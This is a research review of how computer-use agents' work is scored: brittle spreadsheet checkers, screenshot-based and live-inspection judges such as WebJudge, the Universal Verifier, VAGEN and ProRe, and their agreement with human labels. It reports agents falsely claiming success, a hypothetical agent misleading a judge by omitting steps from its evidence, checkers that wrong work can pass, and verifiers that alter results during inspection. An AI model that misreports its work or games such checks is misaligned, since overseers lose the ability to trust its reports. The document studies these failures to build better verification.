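A task published with CUA-Gym makes a good example. The agent copies 50 expenses from a PDF into a spreadsheet. In column I, it recalculates each dollar amount by multiplying the local amount (column D) by the exchange rate (column F). It then highlights in yellow the rows where the result differs from the stated dollar amount by more than a cent, and adds a summary by currency and a pie chart. The PDF contains six such rows. The published checker code would give these scores:

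| Change to the correct spreadsheet | Is the work still correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1.00 |
| Pie chart removed | No | 0.85 |
| Column I multiplies by the wrong column | No | 1.00 |
| Six wrong rows highlighted | No | 1.00 |
| Column I uses the PRODUCT function instead of an asterisk | Yes | 0.85 |

The checker detects the missing chart but misses two serious errors. It accepts any formula in column I that contains an equals sign and an asterisk, and it counts the yellow rows without checking which rows are yellow. It also deducts points for the last change, which is a valid alternative, because the formula has no asterisk. The task had passed all five of CUA-Gym's conditions and both filters, since none of them requires a test with a nearly correct spreadsheet.

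The checker's author could repair it by comparing the yellow rows with the six known discrepancies and testing the results in column I instead of the formulas' text. The second change needs care because the Python library that the checker uses normally returns a formula's text, and it can return the result only if a spreadsheet program has already calculated and saved it. The repaired checker should lower the score for the two errors it missed and give the PRODUCT version 1.00.

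Yin et al. and Zhang et al. also do the reverse, changing the checker to see whether their test solutions are thorough enough. If someone replaced the pie-chart check with an automatic 0.15 points, only the spreadsheet without a chart would reveal the change. Test solutions that didn't include such a spreadsheet would not show whether the chart check works.

Repairing checkers automatically is fairly cheap. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports average model costs of \$1.45 to \$4.42 per task for strengthening existing checkers on command-line and programming tasks, not counting some unmetered calls. At those prices, strengthening the checkers for all of CUA-Gym's tasks would cost roughly \$47,000 to \$142,000. GUI tasks could cost more, because many of the tests would need a virtual machine.

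## What a judge is shown: last screenshots, selected frames or the whole record

A judge can score a task without a script, but its developer has to decide how much of the attempt to show it. Long attempts don't fit easily into one request. Wan and colleagues found that CUAJudge, an existing judge that puts many screenshots into a single request, needed about 80,000 tokens (the units into which a model divides its input) for an attempt with 52 images. They extrapolated that about 90 images would fill a context window of 128,000 tokens. Showing the judge fewer images uses fewer tokens, but it may leave out the one that shows whether the agent did the task.

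### The last screenshot or all of them

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan et al., 2024) describes an early judge that is given the agent's thoughts and actions, but only the final screenshot. That is enough when the result stays on the screen, such as a setting the agent switched on, but not when only an earlier page showed whether the agent had chosen the right search filter.

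WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, gives its judge the agent's final answer and the screenshots from the attempt, but no list of actions. By default, the judge gets at most the last 30 screenshots.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared both designs with human labels for web agents' attempts at 300 tasks. With GPT-4o as the judging model, the final-screenshot judge agreed with people on 79.4% of attempts. WebVoyager's judge, which sees more screenshots, agreed on 73.9%, excluding one agent that gives no final answer. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower agreement mainly to the agents' final answers, which often contained false claims that the judge accepted as true, and also to the large number of screenshots. Both judges agreed with people less often on longer attempts.

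WebVoyager had reported 85.3% agreement on 300 tasks using an older model, GPT-4V, so agreement, like precision, seems to vary with the agents and tasks.

### Selecting the relevant screenshots

Xue and colleagues built their own judge, WebJudge, to search the whole attempt without putting every screenshot into the final request. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and lists the key points that a successful attempt must satisfy. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
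2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a set threshold.
3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and decides whether the attempt succeeded.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, partly because some agents don't give one and partly because the answers are unreliable.

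With GPT-4o, WebJudge agreed with people on 83.6% of attempts, about four points more than the final-screenshot judge. Searching the record helped more when the record was long. The gain was ten points (81.8% versus 71.7%) on attempts by OpenAI's Operator, which often ran to more than 100 screenshots, but only two points (86.7% versus 84.7%) on attempts by SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

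The second step needs one model call per screenshot. To reduce the cost, Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do that step, so each attempt needed two calls to a large model. Agreement was 87.0%, compared with 85.7% when OpenAI's o4-mini did all three steps.

### How the Universal Verifier searches for evidence

WebJudge gives each screenshot one score for the whole task. Several screenshots that clearly show one requirement can all score well while the only evidence for another falls below the threshold. The Universal Verifier, the judge from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, avoids this by selecting screenshots separately for each requirement.

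It begins with a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. A model writes the rubric from the instruction, without seeing the attempt. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, and it tended to choose criteria the agent had already met.

The criteria also have to come from the instruction. One task was to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also had criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The attempt earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those three criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed. Some criteria are conditional, such as reporting a seat price if a direct flight exists, and the verifier counts them only if the condition holds.

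The model first scores the rubric using only the text record of the agent's actions. It then rates every screenshot against every criterion, which gives a matrix with one row per screenshot and one column per criterion. For the March task, part of that matrix might look like this (the scores are invented):

| Screenshot | Sheet renamed to March | Workbook saved | PDF exported to the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
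| 1: workbook open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4: new name on the tab | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5: after Ctrl+S | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 8: export options | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 10: after the export | 6 | 4 | 9 |

For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots and breaks ties in favor of later ones, because they show a more recent state. If it kept one per criterion here, it would keep screenshots 4, 5 and 10. A judge given only the last screenshot would have no image of the save.

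Next, the model examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the criterion. Focusing on a single criterion could help catch the agent that didn't press Ctrl+S. A model asked whether the workbook was saved may be more likely to look for Calc's unsaved-changes mark than one asked to assess the whole attempt.

The model then scores the whole rubric again with this evidence. If a screenshot contradicts something the agent wrote, the screenshot takes precedence. After a separate search for side effects, the model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and that verdict is the outcome reward. The separate rubric score measures how well the agent worked and can be high even when a login page or a CAPTCHA blocked the task.

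Judging a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls, 47 of them to rate the screenshots. The rating calls can run in parallel and use a smaller model.

### The Universal Verifier's error rates

Its developers compared it with the other two judges on two sets of attempts at web tasks by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's own annotators labeled 140 attempts, and external annotators managed by the company Browserbase labeled another 106. In some runs, all three judges used GPT-5.2. FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates.

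| Judge | Model | Microsoft set: FP | FN | Kappa | Browserbase set: FP | FN | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

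With GPT-5.2, the two older judges accepted far fewer failed attempts but rejected more successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa fell on the Microsoft set. The Universal Verifier accepted almost no failed attempts but rejected nearly a third of the successful ones on both sets.

The developers attribute the advantage to the verifier's design rather than the model, and their results with other models partly support this. On the Microsoft set, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.53 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge with the same model. With o4-mini it had a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge. But with GPT-4o it also accepted 36% of failed attempts, so the very low false positive rate depends on a strong model as well. Better screenshot selection explains at most part of the improvement, since the developers estimate that good rubrics alone produced about half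 of the gain in kappa during development.

Both sets of labels also give the Universal Verifier an advantage. Its main developer revised it over 32 experiments by checking its agreement with human labels, and the Microsoft set served as the test set for this kind of tuning. On the Browserbase set, the annotators first judged each attempt without help, then read the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their judgments. The table uses the labels from this second stage.

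The annotators changed 34 judgments about success, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had reported a fault. Some of these changes corrected real oversights. One annotator had accepted the used Porsche that an agent chose as the cheapest, because the agent had set all the right search filters, and then noticed a cheaper car in the results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the data aren't enough to distinguish these cases from real corrections.

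Against the first-stage labels, the verifier's false positive rate was still 0.05, but its false negative rate was 0.62. Its kappa with those labels was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the annotators. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for the labels that its reasoning had influenced. The low false positive rate is the more reliable result, because it appears in both sets and at both stages.

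### A text timeline or a video

SeekJudge, which Wan and colleagues built as a reward for training, first turns the attempt into a text timeline. For each step, one prompt (Condense) describes what changed between the screenshots before and after the action. Another (Ground) takes a raw action, such as a click at position 128, 453, and identifies the button or field there. Both prompts can run while the agent is still working.

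With a third prompt (Seek), a model reads the timeline and tries to reach a verdict. If the timeline doesn't contain enough evidence, the model selects a screenshot and asks a specific question about it. With a fourth prompt (Analyze), a model receives only that question and screenshot and answers in text. This can repeat for up to eight rounds. The same model can serve all four roles, and none of them involves reading more than two images at once. For an attempt with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with CUAJudge's 80,000.

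Wan and colleagues tested this system with parts removed, using two strong models on 278 human-labelled attempts. The full system had an F1 of 74.9%. Removing the questions about individual screenshots lowered it to 72.6%, and also removing the descriptions of what changed lowered it to 67.1%. The written timeline apparently accounts for most of the gain, and looking at screenshots again adds a little.

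In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ExeVRM to judge from the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step, without any of the agent's text. To make long videos fit, the software divides each frame into small patches and drops those in large uniform areas, such as an empty background. It also drops any patch that is almost identical to the last one it kept at the same position, so a toolbar that never changes is kept only once.

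Pruning lets ExeVRM use a higher resolution, which matters because the decisive detail can be a few small letters. For the version with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 81.5% with frames 360 pixels high to 84.7% with pruned frames 720 pixels high, and recall rose from 80.5% to 87.7%. The best general model in the comparison, ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro, had 80.3% accuracy.

That overall figure may overstate how well ExeVRM scores real agents. Most of its source recordings show successful work, so Song and colleagues created failures by pairing a recording with a similar instruction that it didn't fulfill. Three of the four groups in their 789-example test come from data with such artificial failures. In the remaining group, agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks, ExeVRM's accuracy was 82.5%, the same as GPT-5.2's and below Seed-2.0 Pro's 85.1%. This group covers only ten tasks, too few to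 establish which model is better, but the results give no sign that ExeVRM has an advantage on real failures.

### What happens when the input changes

These systems differ in many ways at once. Three experiments changed only the input and kept the rest of the judge the same.

Wan and colleagues tested whether extra screenshots hurt a judge that already has the one it needs. They took 123 attempts that could each be judged from a single screenshot and always included that screenshot in the input to CUAJudge, which ran on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B. As they added other screenshots from the same attempt, F1 fell from 68% to 61%. Precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly, so the extra images made the judge more likely to accept failed attempts. Images of meaningless noise that took up the same number of tokens did not have this effect, so the problem for this judge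 was the competing content rather than the length of the input. The experiment tested only this one small model, and a stronger one might cope better.

A much broader experiment found that the choice of screenshots hardly mattered. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 attempts with human labels. Each judge received the last five screenshots along with the agent's thoughts and actions for every step. The researchers then changed the input for twelve of the models:

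| Change | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last three screenshots, or the first and last two, instead of the last five | less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No thoughts, but the actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No thoughts or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

Varying the number of final screenshots from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend. The changed verdicts in the first row may be mostly chance, because rerunning a judge on the same input with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Removing all the text had a much larger effect than rerunning the judge. The loss was several times larger on web tasks, where the words an agent typed can still reveal its goal long after they have left the screen.

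Lù and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied what their judge, GPT-4o mini, received about the final page. The judge always had the agent's reasoning and actions. Its F1 was 70.8% when it also had the final screenshot, 71.7% with the page's accessibility tree instead, 70.6% with both and 66.7% with neither. The judge could therefore reach most of its correct verdicts without direct evidence of the page. The screenshot alone gave the highest precision (64.5%) and the tree alone the highest recall (86.1%), but these are small differences for a single model.

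The finding by Sun and colleagues that screenshots hardly matter need not contradict the gains of WebJudge and the Universal Verifier, because the experiment varied only how many screenshots from the end of the attempt went into one fixed prompt. If the decisive image comes from step 12 of a 60-step attempt, neither the last three screenshots nor the last sixteen include it. A number large enough to include it also adds other images, which may distract the judge, as in the padding experiment. The agent's text also stayed in the input, and it often decided the verdict whatever the images showed. The experiment didn't test a judge that searches the entire attempt and asks a specific question about a few images.

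The average also obscures that a search matters most on long attempts. When Sun and colleagues ran eight judges on OSWorld attempts, accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on attempts longer than 16 steps, and the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. They attribute this to showing the judges only the last five screenshots, which can't confirm that the agent completed a long task. This fits WebJudge's large advantage on Operator's attempts. For a short task, the last few screenshots and the action history may be enough, and the extra calls needed for a search would add little.

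### Whether to believe the agent's own account

The text that helps a judge most can also mislead it. An agent's record contains a log of its actions and the agent's claims about what those actions achieved, and the claims can be wrong.

Lù and colleagues describe an agent that had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that this was the right one, and a judge that wasn't shown the screenshots accepted the claim. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then said it had succeeded. The judge repeated this in its reasoning and accepted the attempt. Sun and colleagues think this reliance on the agent's account explains much of the leniency bias they found in most judges.

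Leaving out the agent's text also has drawbacks. WebJudge ignores the final answer, which protects it from false claims, but on some tasks the answer is what the user asked for. One agent in the Browserbase set had to list the neighborhood maps of Brooklyn. It found the right page and extracted the names, but never gave them to the user. A judge can detect that failure only if it receives the agent's final answer. ExeVRM receives no text from the agent, so it has the same difficulty with any answer that never appears on the screen.

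In the ablation by Sun and colleagues, removing the agent's thoughts lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points as long as the actions remained. This suggests a compromise in which the judge keeps the log of actions but gives less weight to the agent's commentary. SeekJudge's timeline is close to this, since it describes the changes between screenshots and the elements the agent clicked.

The Universal Verifier keeps the whole record but treats the agent's statements as claims to check. It scores the rubric once from the text and once with the screenshots, then looks for a false claim behind any difference between the two scores. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the agent had opened the paper's abstract, which gave 2.8%. The verifier caught the error because a screenshot contained the correct number.

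The method depends on such a screenshot. If an agent forgets to press Ctrl+S but says it saved the workbook, the screenshots may not clearly show that it didn't.

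## Judges that inspect the live environment after the attempt

Even a very capable model can't judge an attempt from a recording that doesn't show whether the task was done, so some judges operate the computer or phone themselves after the agent stops.

In *Interactive Reward Agent*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the Shi group at Scale AI) sorted 321 attempts at desktop tasks by the evidence a judge would need. Only 40 were of a kind whose result is usually visible in the interface. Another 192 required inspecting a file, and 89 required checking a stored setting or other hidden state. The researchers chose tasks that emphasize files and hidden state, so ordinary GUI work may require these checks less often. In one task, the agent had to stop Chrome from opening funbrain.com at startup. The screenshots from before and after the attempt showed the same general settings page, but Chrome's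 profile files showed whether the agent had succeeded.

### How VAGEN checks an attempt

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, introduced VAGEN, which gives a vision-language model control of the machine the agent has just used. Another model first shortens the agent's log to one sentence per step, keeping what the agent saw and did but dropping its plans. The verifier then works from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

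1. It reads the instruction, the shortened log and the last screenshot, and gives a verdict if they settle the matter.
2. If they don't, it requests earlier screenshots.
3. If it still can't decide, it runs shell commands or Python code on the machine, or uses the mouse and keyboard. On Android, it can only operate the screen.

In one task, the agent had to turn on Ubuntu's Do Not Disturb mode. It clicked the switch, the panel closed, and the agent reported success. The verifier looked at two earlier screenshots, which didn't show whether the click had worked. It then opened the panel, found the switch off, confirmed this with shell commands, and judged the attempt a failure.

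Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks and on AndroidWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, attempted the tasks. All the judges ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, including ProRe, an earlier judge with live access. The table gives the judges' accuracy, measured against human labels for OSWorld-Verified.

| Judge | OSWorld-Verified, Claude's attempts | OSWorld-Verified, UI-TARS's attempts | AndroidWorld, Claude's attempts | AndroidWorld, UI-TARS's attempts |
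|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% | 77.6% | 84.5% |
| Passive, many screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| Passive, many screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.2% |

The reported precision and recall imply that, of Claude's 125 failed OSWorld attempts, VAGEN accepted about 14 (11%) as successes, ProRe about 24 (19%), and the best passive judge about 30 (24%). On AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks, VAGEN leads ProRe by two attempts for each agent.

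On OSWorld, the passive judges saw at most the last 15 screenshots of attempts that could run to 50 steps, which put them at a disadvantage. But Cui and colleagues also tested VAGEN without its tools for inspecting the machine, while still letting it request any earlier screenshot. Its agreement with the official checkers fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on Claude's attempts and from 85.0% to 79.2% on UI-TARS's. The best passive judges reached 78.1% and 78.9%, respectively, so live access explains nearly all of VAGEN's advantage.

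Agreement with the checkers is lower than agreement with people because the checkers rejected 34 of Claude's attempts that two human annotators both accepted. These were about 21% of the checkers' rejections, which is within the 7% to 25% range consistent with Dong and colleagues' smaller sample.

Live access helps less if the model is weak. Wang and colleagues, who developed VeriCUA, tested VAGEN with a 4-billion-parameter model. VAGEN agreed with the checkers on 65.3% of OSWorld attempts. A passive judge using the same model reached 71.5%, helped by a majority vote over four runs.

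### How ProRe divides the work

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang et al., 2025) uses one model to decide what to check and another to do the checking. The reasoner, a general model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads the instruction and writes a new task whose result should reveal whether the agent succeeded. The actor, a model trained to operate apps, carries out that task. If the original instruction was to take two photos, the actor looks for new photos in the gallery.

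The actor then summarizes the original recording and its own findings as short claims. The reasoner discards irrelevant claims and compares the rest. For example, if the recording suggests that the agent took two photos but the gallery contains only one, the reasoner must resolve the contradiction before it gives a verdict.

ProRe averaged 93.7% accuracy on more than 3,000 attempts from three Android benchmarks, compared with 88.4% for the best passive judge. On 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld, it scored 92.0%, against 88.0%. On 46 Chrome tasks, it scored 93.5%, against 87.0%, a difference of three attempts. The benchmarks' checkers supplied the labels.

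Inspection can also introduce errors. In an AndroidWorld test by Dai and colleagues, a version of ProRe without live access wrongly accepted 7.7% of all attempts and wrongly rejected 3.4%. With live access but only a simple rule for choosing checks, it wrongly accepted 2.6% and wrongly rejected 7.9%. The complete system, with better checks, comparison of claims and repeated inspection, wrongly accepted 2.6% and wrongly rejected 2.6%.

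The extra rejections probably occur because an actor that fails to find evidence may conclude that none exists. The Interactive Reward Agent has a similar bias by design, since it treats any condition it can't verify as unmet. Running on GPT-5.5, it wrongly accepted 8 of 169 failures but wrongly rejected 34 of 152 successes. Even so, its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 78.5% for the same model given only the first and last screenshots.

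### An agent that collects its own proof

*SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trains the agent itself to provide the evidence. After finishing a task, the agent selects the steps that best prove the result. If no step proves it, the agent can take further actions to create proof. For example, clicking "Add extension" in a browser only closes a dialog, so the agent could then look for the extension's icon in the toolbar.

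The agent submits step numbers, and the software retrieves the recorded action and resulting observation for each one, which prevents the agent from inventing evidence. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, receives the instruction, the agent's final message and the selected evidence, but not the rest of the recording.

During training, the agent earned 0.2 points for submitting relevant evidence, even if it proved that the agent had failed. It earned another 0.8 if the judge found proof of success in at least two of three readings. The agent lost 1 point for incorrectly formatted output, and the reward also penalized large sets of evidence. By the end of training, agents submitted an average of about 1.5 items per attempt.

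The researchers tested the agents on 138 tasks from AndroidLab, another phone benchmark. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 10.1% to 26.8% after an imitation phase, and to 36.2% after reinforcement learning, which matched the much larger DeepSeek V3.1. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate rose from 5.1% to 31.2%. These agents read text descriptions of the screen instead of screenshots, and another language model decided whether they had succeeded. The experiments didn't include an agent trained by the same method with an ordinary judge, so they don't establish how much of the gain came from collecting evidence.

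An agent that chooses its own evidence can also leave out what counts against it. In the March task, it could mislead the judge with genuine evidence by submitting the steps in which it saved the workbook and exported the PDF, but omitting a later step in which it undid the renaming and saved again.

Cai and colleagues instruct the judge to assume that anything absent from the evidence didn't happen, so an agent gets no credit for work it hasn't proved. But the same rule protects an agent that accidentally deletes a file and leaves that step out of its evidence. The penalty for large sets of evidence discourages the agent from overwhelming the judge, but it also gives the agent a reason to omit context.

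### Whether checking is easier than doing

These systems rely on a premise that Cui and colleagues call "easy to verify, hard to solve". As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, averaging 28.5 steps. As VAGEN's verifier, it agreed with the checkers on 83.1% of those attempts, averaging 17.4 steps. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a verifier that always answered "success" would have agreed with the checkers on 55.9% of the attempts.

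Dai and colleagues make a fairer comparison, because the same agent attempted both kinds of task. On AndroidWorld, it completed 66.7% of the checking tasks and 53.6% of the original ones. On AndroidLab, it completed 65.9% and 27.5%. Checking was easier on average and took roughly half as many steps on both benchmarks, but the agent still failed about a third of the checking tasks.

The premise holds for a task in which the agent had to move a note called shy_king_copy.md from one folder to another. Moving it took 11 steps, and checking the destination took five. The instruction named both the file and the folder, so the verifier had a specific file and location to check. A passive judge got this case wrong because the last screenshot showed a different file with a similar name.

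Checking a result can require repeating the main part of the task. In one task, the agent had to find the price of a new set of pedal arms on a photographed receipt and write it in a document. Reading the document was easy, but the Interactive Reward Agent also had to find and read the receipt to learn the correct price. It looked for text-recognition software, clicked in the wrong places, and finally opened and enlarged the image. The check took 17 steps.

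Checking success can also be harder than checking failure. If a task requires notes on every slide of a presentation, one slide without notes proves that the agent failed, but the verifier has to check every slide to confirm success. In an example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 requested a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict, while VeriCUA looked for a slide without notes and stopped when it found one.

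A verifier with live access can still check the wrong thing. In another task, the user asked the agent to mirror an image horizontally in GIMP. The Interactive Reward Agent found the operation in the undo history and accepted the attempt, although a save dialog was still open and the agent hadn't saved the result. The verifier could have checked the file, but it judged that the instruction didn't require saving.

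Some disagreements with the checkers may not be the verifier's fault. One user asked for the Solarized Dark theme in the terminal. The Interactive Reward Agent rejected the attempt because it found a different dark theme, but the checker accepted any dark theme. Shi and colleagues count this as the agent's error, even though its verdict fits the instruction better than the checker's.

### What inspection costs and what it can change

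The machine has to stay available until the verifier finishes, which delays the next attempt. VAGEN adds 17.4 steps to the agent's 28.5, so the machine could be in use about 60% longer if all steps took the same time. The real figure may be lower because looking up a stored screenshot is quick.

Token use varies widely between attempts. With GPT-5.5, the Interactive Reward Agent used a median of 14,900 tokens per attempt but a mean of 59,500, because a few checks took far longer than the rest. Judging from two screenshots used about 3,050 tokens. ProRe costs about \$0.06 per attempt, so scoring the 4,800 attempts in the SeekJudge training run at that price would cost about \$288.

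Inspection can also alter the result. If a verifier closes Calc in the March task, the program may ask whether to save the workbook. Clicking Save would hide the agent's failure to save, while discarding the changes would destroy evidence of what the agent had done.

The Interactive Reward Agent's results suggest that a judge can change the environment while inspecting it. For each test, Shi and colleagues replayed the recorded attempts, let a judge evaluate the resulting states and then ran the checkers. The checkers counted 171 successes among the 321 attempts after passive judging, and 164, 157 and 152 after inspection by the Interactive Reward Agent with three different models. Replays can vary, but all three totals were lower, so inspection probably damaged some correct results.

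This also makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret. If a verifier damages a correct result and then reports a failure, the checker will agree that the attempt failed. Wang and colleagues avoid this in VeriCUA's training by recording the checker's verdict before inspection begins.

These changes make it difficult to run a second check on the same final state. Restoring a snapshot takes time and storage, and replaying the agent's actions may produce a different result. Cui and colleagues therefore tested a read-only version of VAGEN, which can run several checks in a row on one machine and take a majority vote. The verifier is prompted not to change important evidence, and a second model reviews its actions. Neither safeguard makes changes technically impossible, and Cui and colleagues recommend running verifiers in isolated environments with limited permissions.

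## How often judges agree with people

Most judges work only from a recording. Researchers have compared their verdicts with human labels for attempts on websites, desktop computers and phones.

### Twelve judges on web tasks

AgentRewardBench, which Lù and colleagues released in April 2025, contains the same 1,302 web attempts they used to test the official checkers. Six researchers who study web agents labeled the attempts using the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website if the screenshots weren't enough. For each attempt they recorded whether the agent had reached the goal, whether it had done anything unnecessary that could cause side effects, and whether it had got stuck repeating itself. They discussed ambiguous attempts until they settled on a label.

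Three of the twelve judges in the comparison came from earlier work. The other nine were general models given a simple prompt, the agent's reasoning and actions, and either the last screenshot or the last page's accessibility tree. None reached 70% precision. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree came closest, with a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed.

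Precision was low partly because few attempts succeeded. The experts judged only 356 of the 1,302 attempts successful, according to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. At that success rate, GPT-4o's figures work out to a false positive rate of about 14%. If half the attempts had succeeded, a judge with the same error rates would have had about 86% precision.

GPT-4o also overestimated how well most agents did. On WebArena, it put Qwen2.5-VL's success rate at 52.6%, while the experts put it at 33.3%. It put the GPT-4o-based agent's rate at 50.0%, compared with the experts' 42.3%. Both the judge and the official checkers therefore ranked the two agents in the wrong order, although the checkers underestimated both agents.

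Some errors came from the judge overlooking part of the instruction. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge accepted the attempt, writing that the agent had purchased the cereal. Another agent found the travel time the user wanted but reported that the task was impossible instead of giving the answer, and the judge accepted that attempt too.

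Later judges have passed 70% precision on this benchmark. Wan and colleagues list WebJudge with o4-mini at 82.0% and CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini at 75.2%. But WebJudge accepted only 47.8% of the real successes and CUAJudge only 53.6%, so they gained precision by rejecting many more successes than earlier judges did.

### Desktop tasks and unanimous votes

*CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models as judges of seven agents' attempts at OSWorld desktop tasks. The first preprint (2025) reports that people labeled 272 attempts, of which 139 had succeeded. The researchers left out tasks that either no agent or nearly every agent had completed, as well as attempts of 25 steps or more.

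GLM-4.5V, an open model with 106 billion parameters, had the highest precision of any single judge, at 82.9%, and an accuracy of 80.1%. It was given a strict prompt that also asked it to look for redundant steps and the first error. With a looser prompt, its recall rose from 77.0% to 92.8%, but its precision fell to 76.8%.

The researchers examined 53 of this model's errors with the strict prompt. They attributed 19 to faulty reasoning, 16 to misread screenshots, 9 to misunderstood actions and 8 to missing knowledge of the software. In one attempt, the agent applied strikethrough to a line but missed the last few characters, and the judge didn't notice. In another, the user wanted larger text, but the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge accepted this because it didn't distinguish between the two settings.

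Only one of the 53 errors occurred because the screenshots lacked the necessary evidence. This suggests that a model better at reading screenshots could avoid most of these errors. However, the attempts came from a public archive of recordings, so the annotators couldn't inspect the machines either and may have missed faults that no screenshot showed.

To make the verdicts more reliable, Lin and colleagues combine three judges: Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict prompt, and GLM-4.5V with each of the two prompts. An attempt counts as a success if all three accept it and as a failure if all three reject it. If they disagree, the system gives no verdict. In the 2026 version of the paper, 88.0% of the attempts that all three judges accepted had succeeded, and 95.3% of those that all three rejected had failed. The preprint's figures were 89.8% and 93.3%.

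In the same preprint, the three judges agreed on 178 of the 272 attempts and were correct on 163 of those (92%). The other 94 attempts, about a third, received no verdict because the judges disagreed. A majority vote by the same judges gave a verdict on all 272 and was correct on 83.1%. These figures imply that the majority was correct on only about two-thirds of those 94 attempts.

A training run can discard undecided attempts and generate more, but a benchmark needs a verdict on every attempt. Discarding the undecided ones may also remove valuable training examples, a risk the preprint mentions but doesn't test.

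### OSReward's comparison of 27 judges

OSReward, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2026, covers more platforms and more judges. Annotators wrote new tasks for websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, and agents based on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen attempted them in up to 100 steps. Three annotators labeled each attempt independently. If they disagreed, two senior reviewers settled the label together. The reviewers dropped 109 attempts with quality problems, which left 440 successes and 579 failures. Labeling and review took about 800 hours.

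Under one deliberately strict rule, an attempt counted as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer without finding or confirming it on the computer. The judges' prompt contained the same rule.

When given the last five screenshots and the agent's full text, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy, 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both at 89.5%. These differences are too small to show which is best. Sun and colleagues describe about 90% as a common working standard for a training reward, and only the top few models came near it. The newest of these came out in spring 2026, so later models may do better.

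The researchers also selected a hard subset of 284 attempts, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. They deliberately included more failures, which make up 70% of the subset. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell to 69.7% on this subset, and the average across all the judges was 52%.

### Why accuracy misleads on the hard subset

A judge that always answered "fail" would also score 69.7% on the hard subset, because 198 of the 284 attempts failed. It would be useless as a reward, since identical scores within a group give GRPO no training signal.

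Sun and colleagues report two measures to distinguish a useful judge from one that always gives the same answer. Success recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and failure recall is the share of real failures that it rejects. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 50% for any judge whose answer never changes.

| Judge | All attempts: accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall | Hard subset: accuracy | Success recall | Failure recall |
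|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
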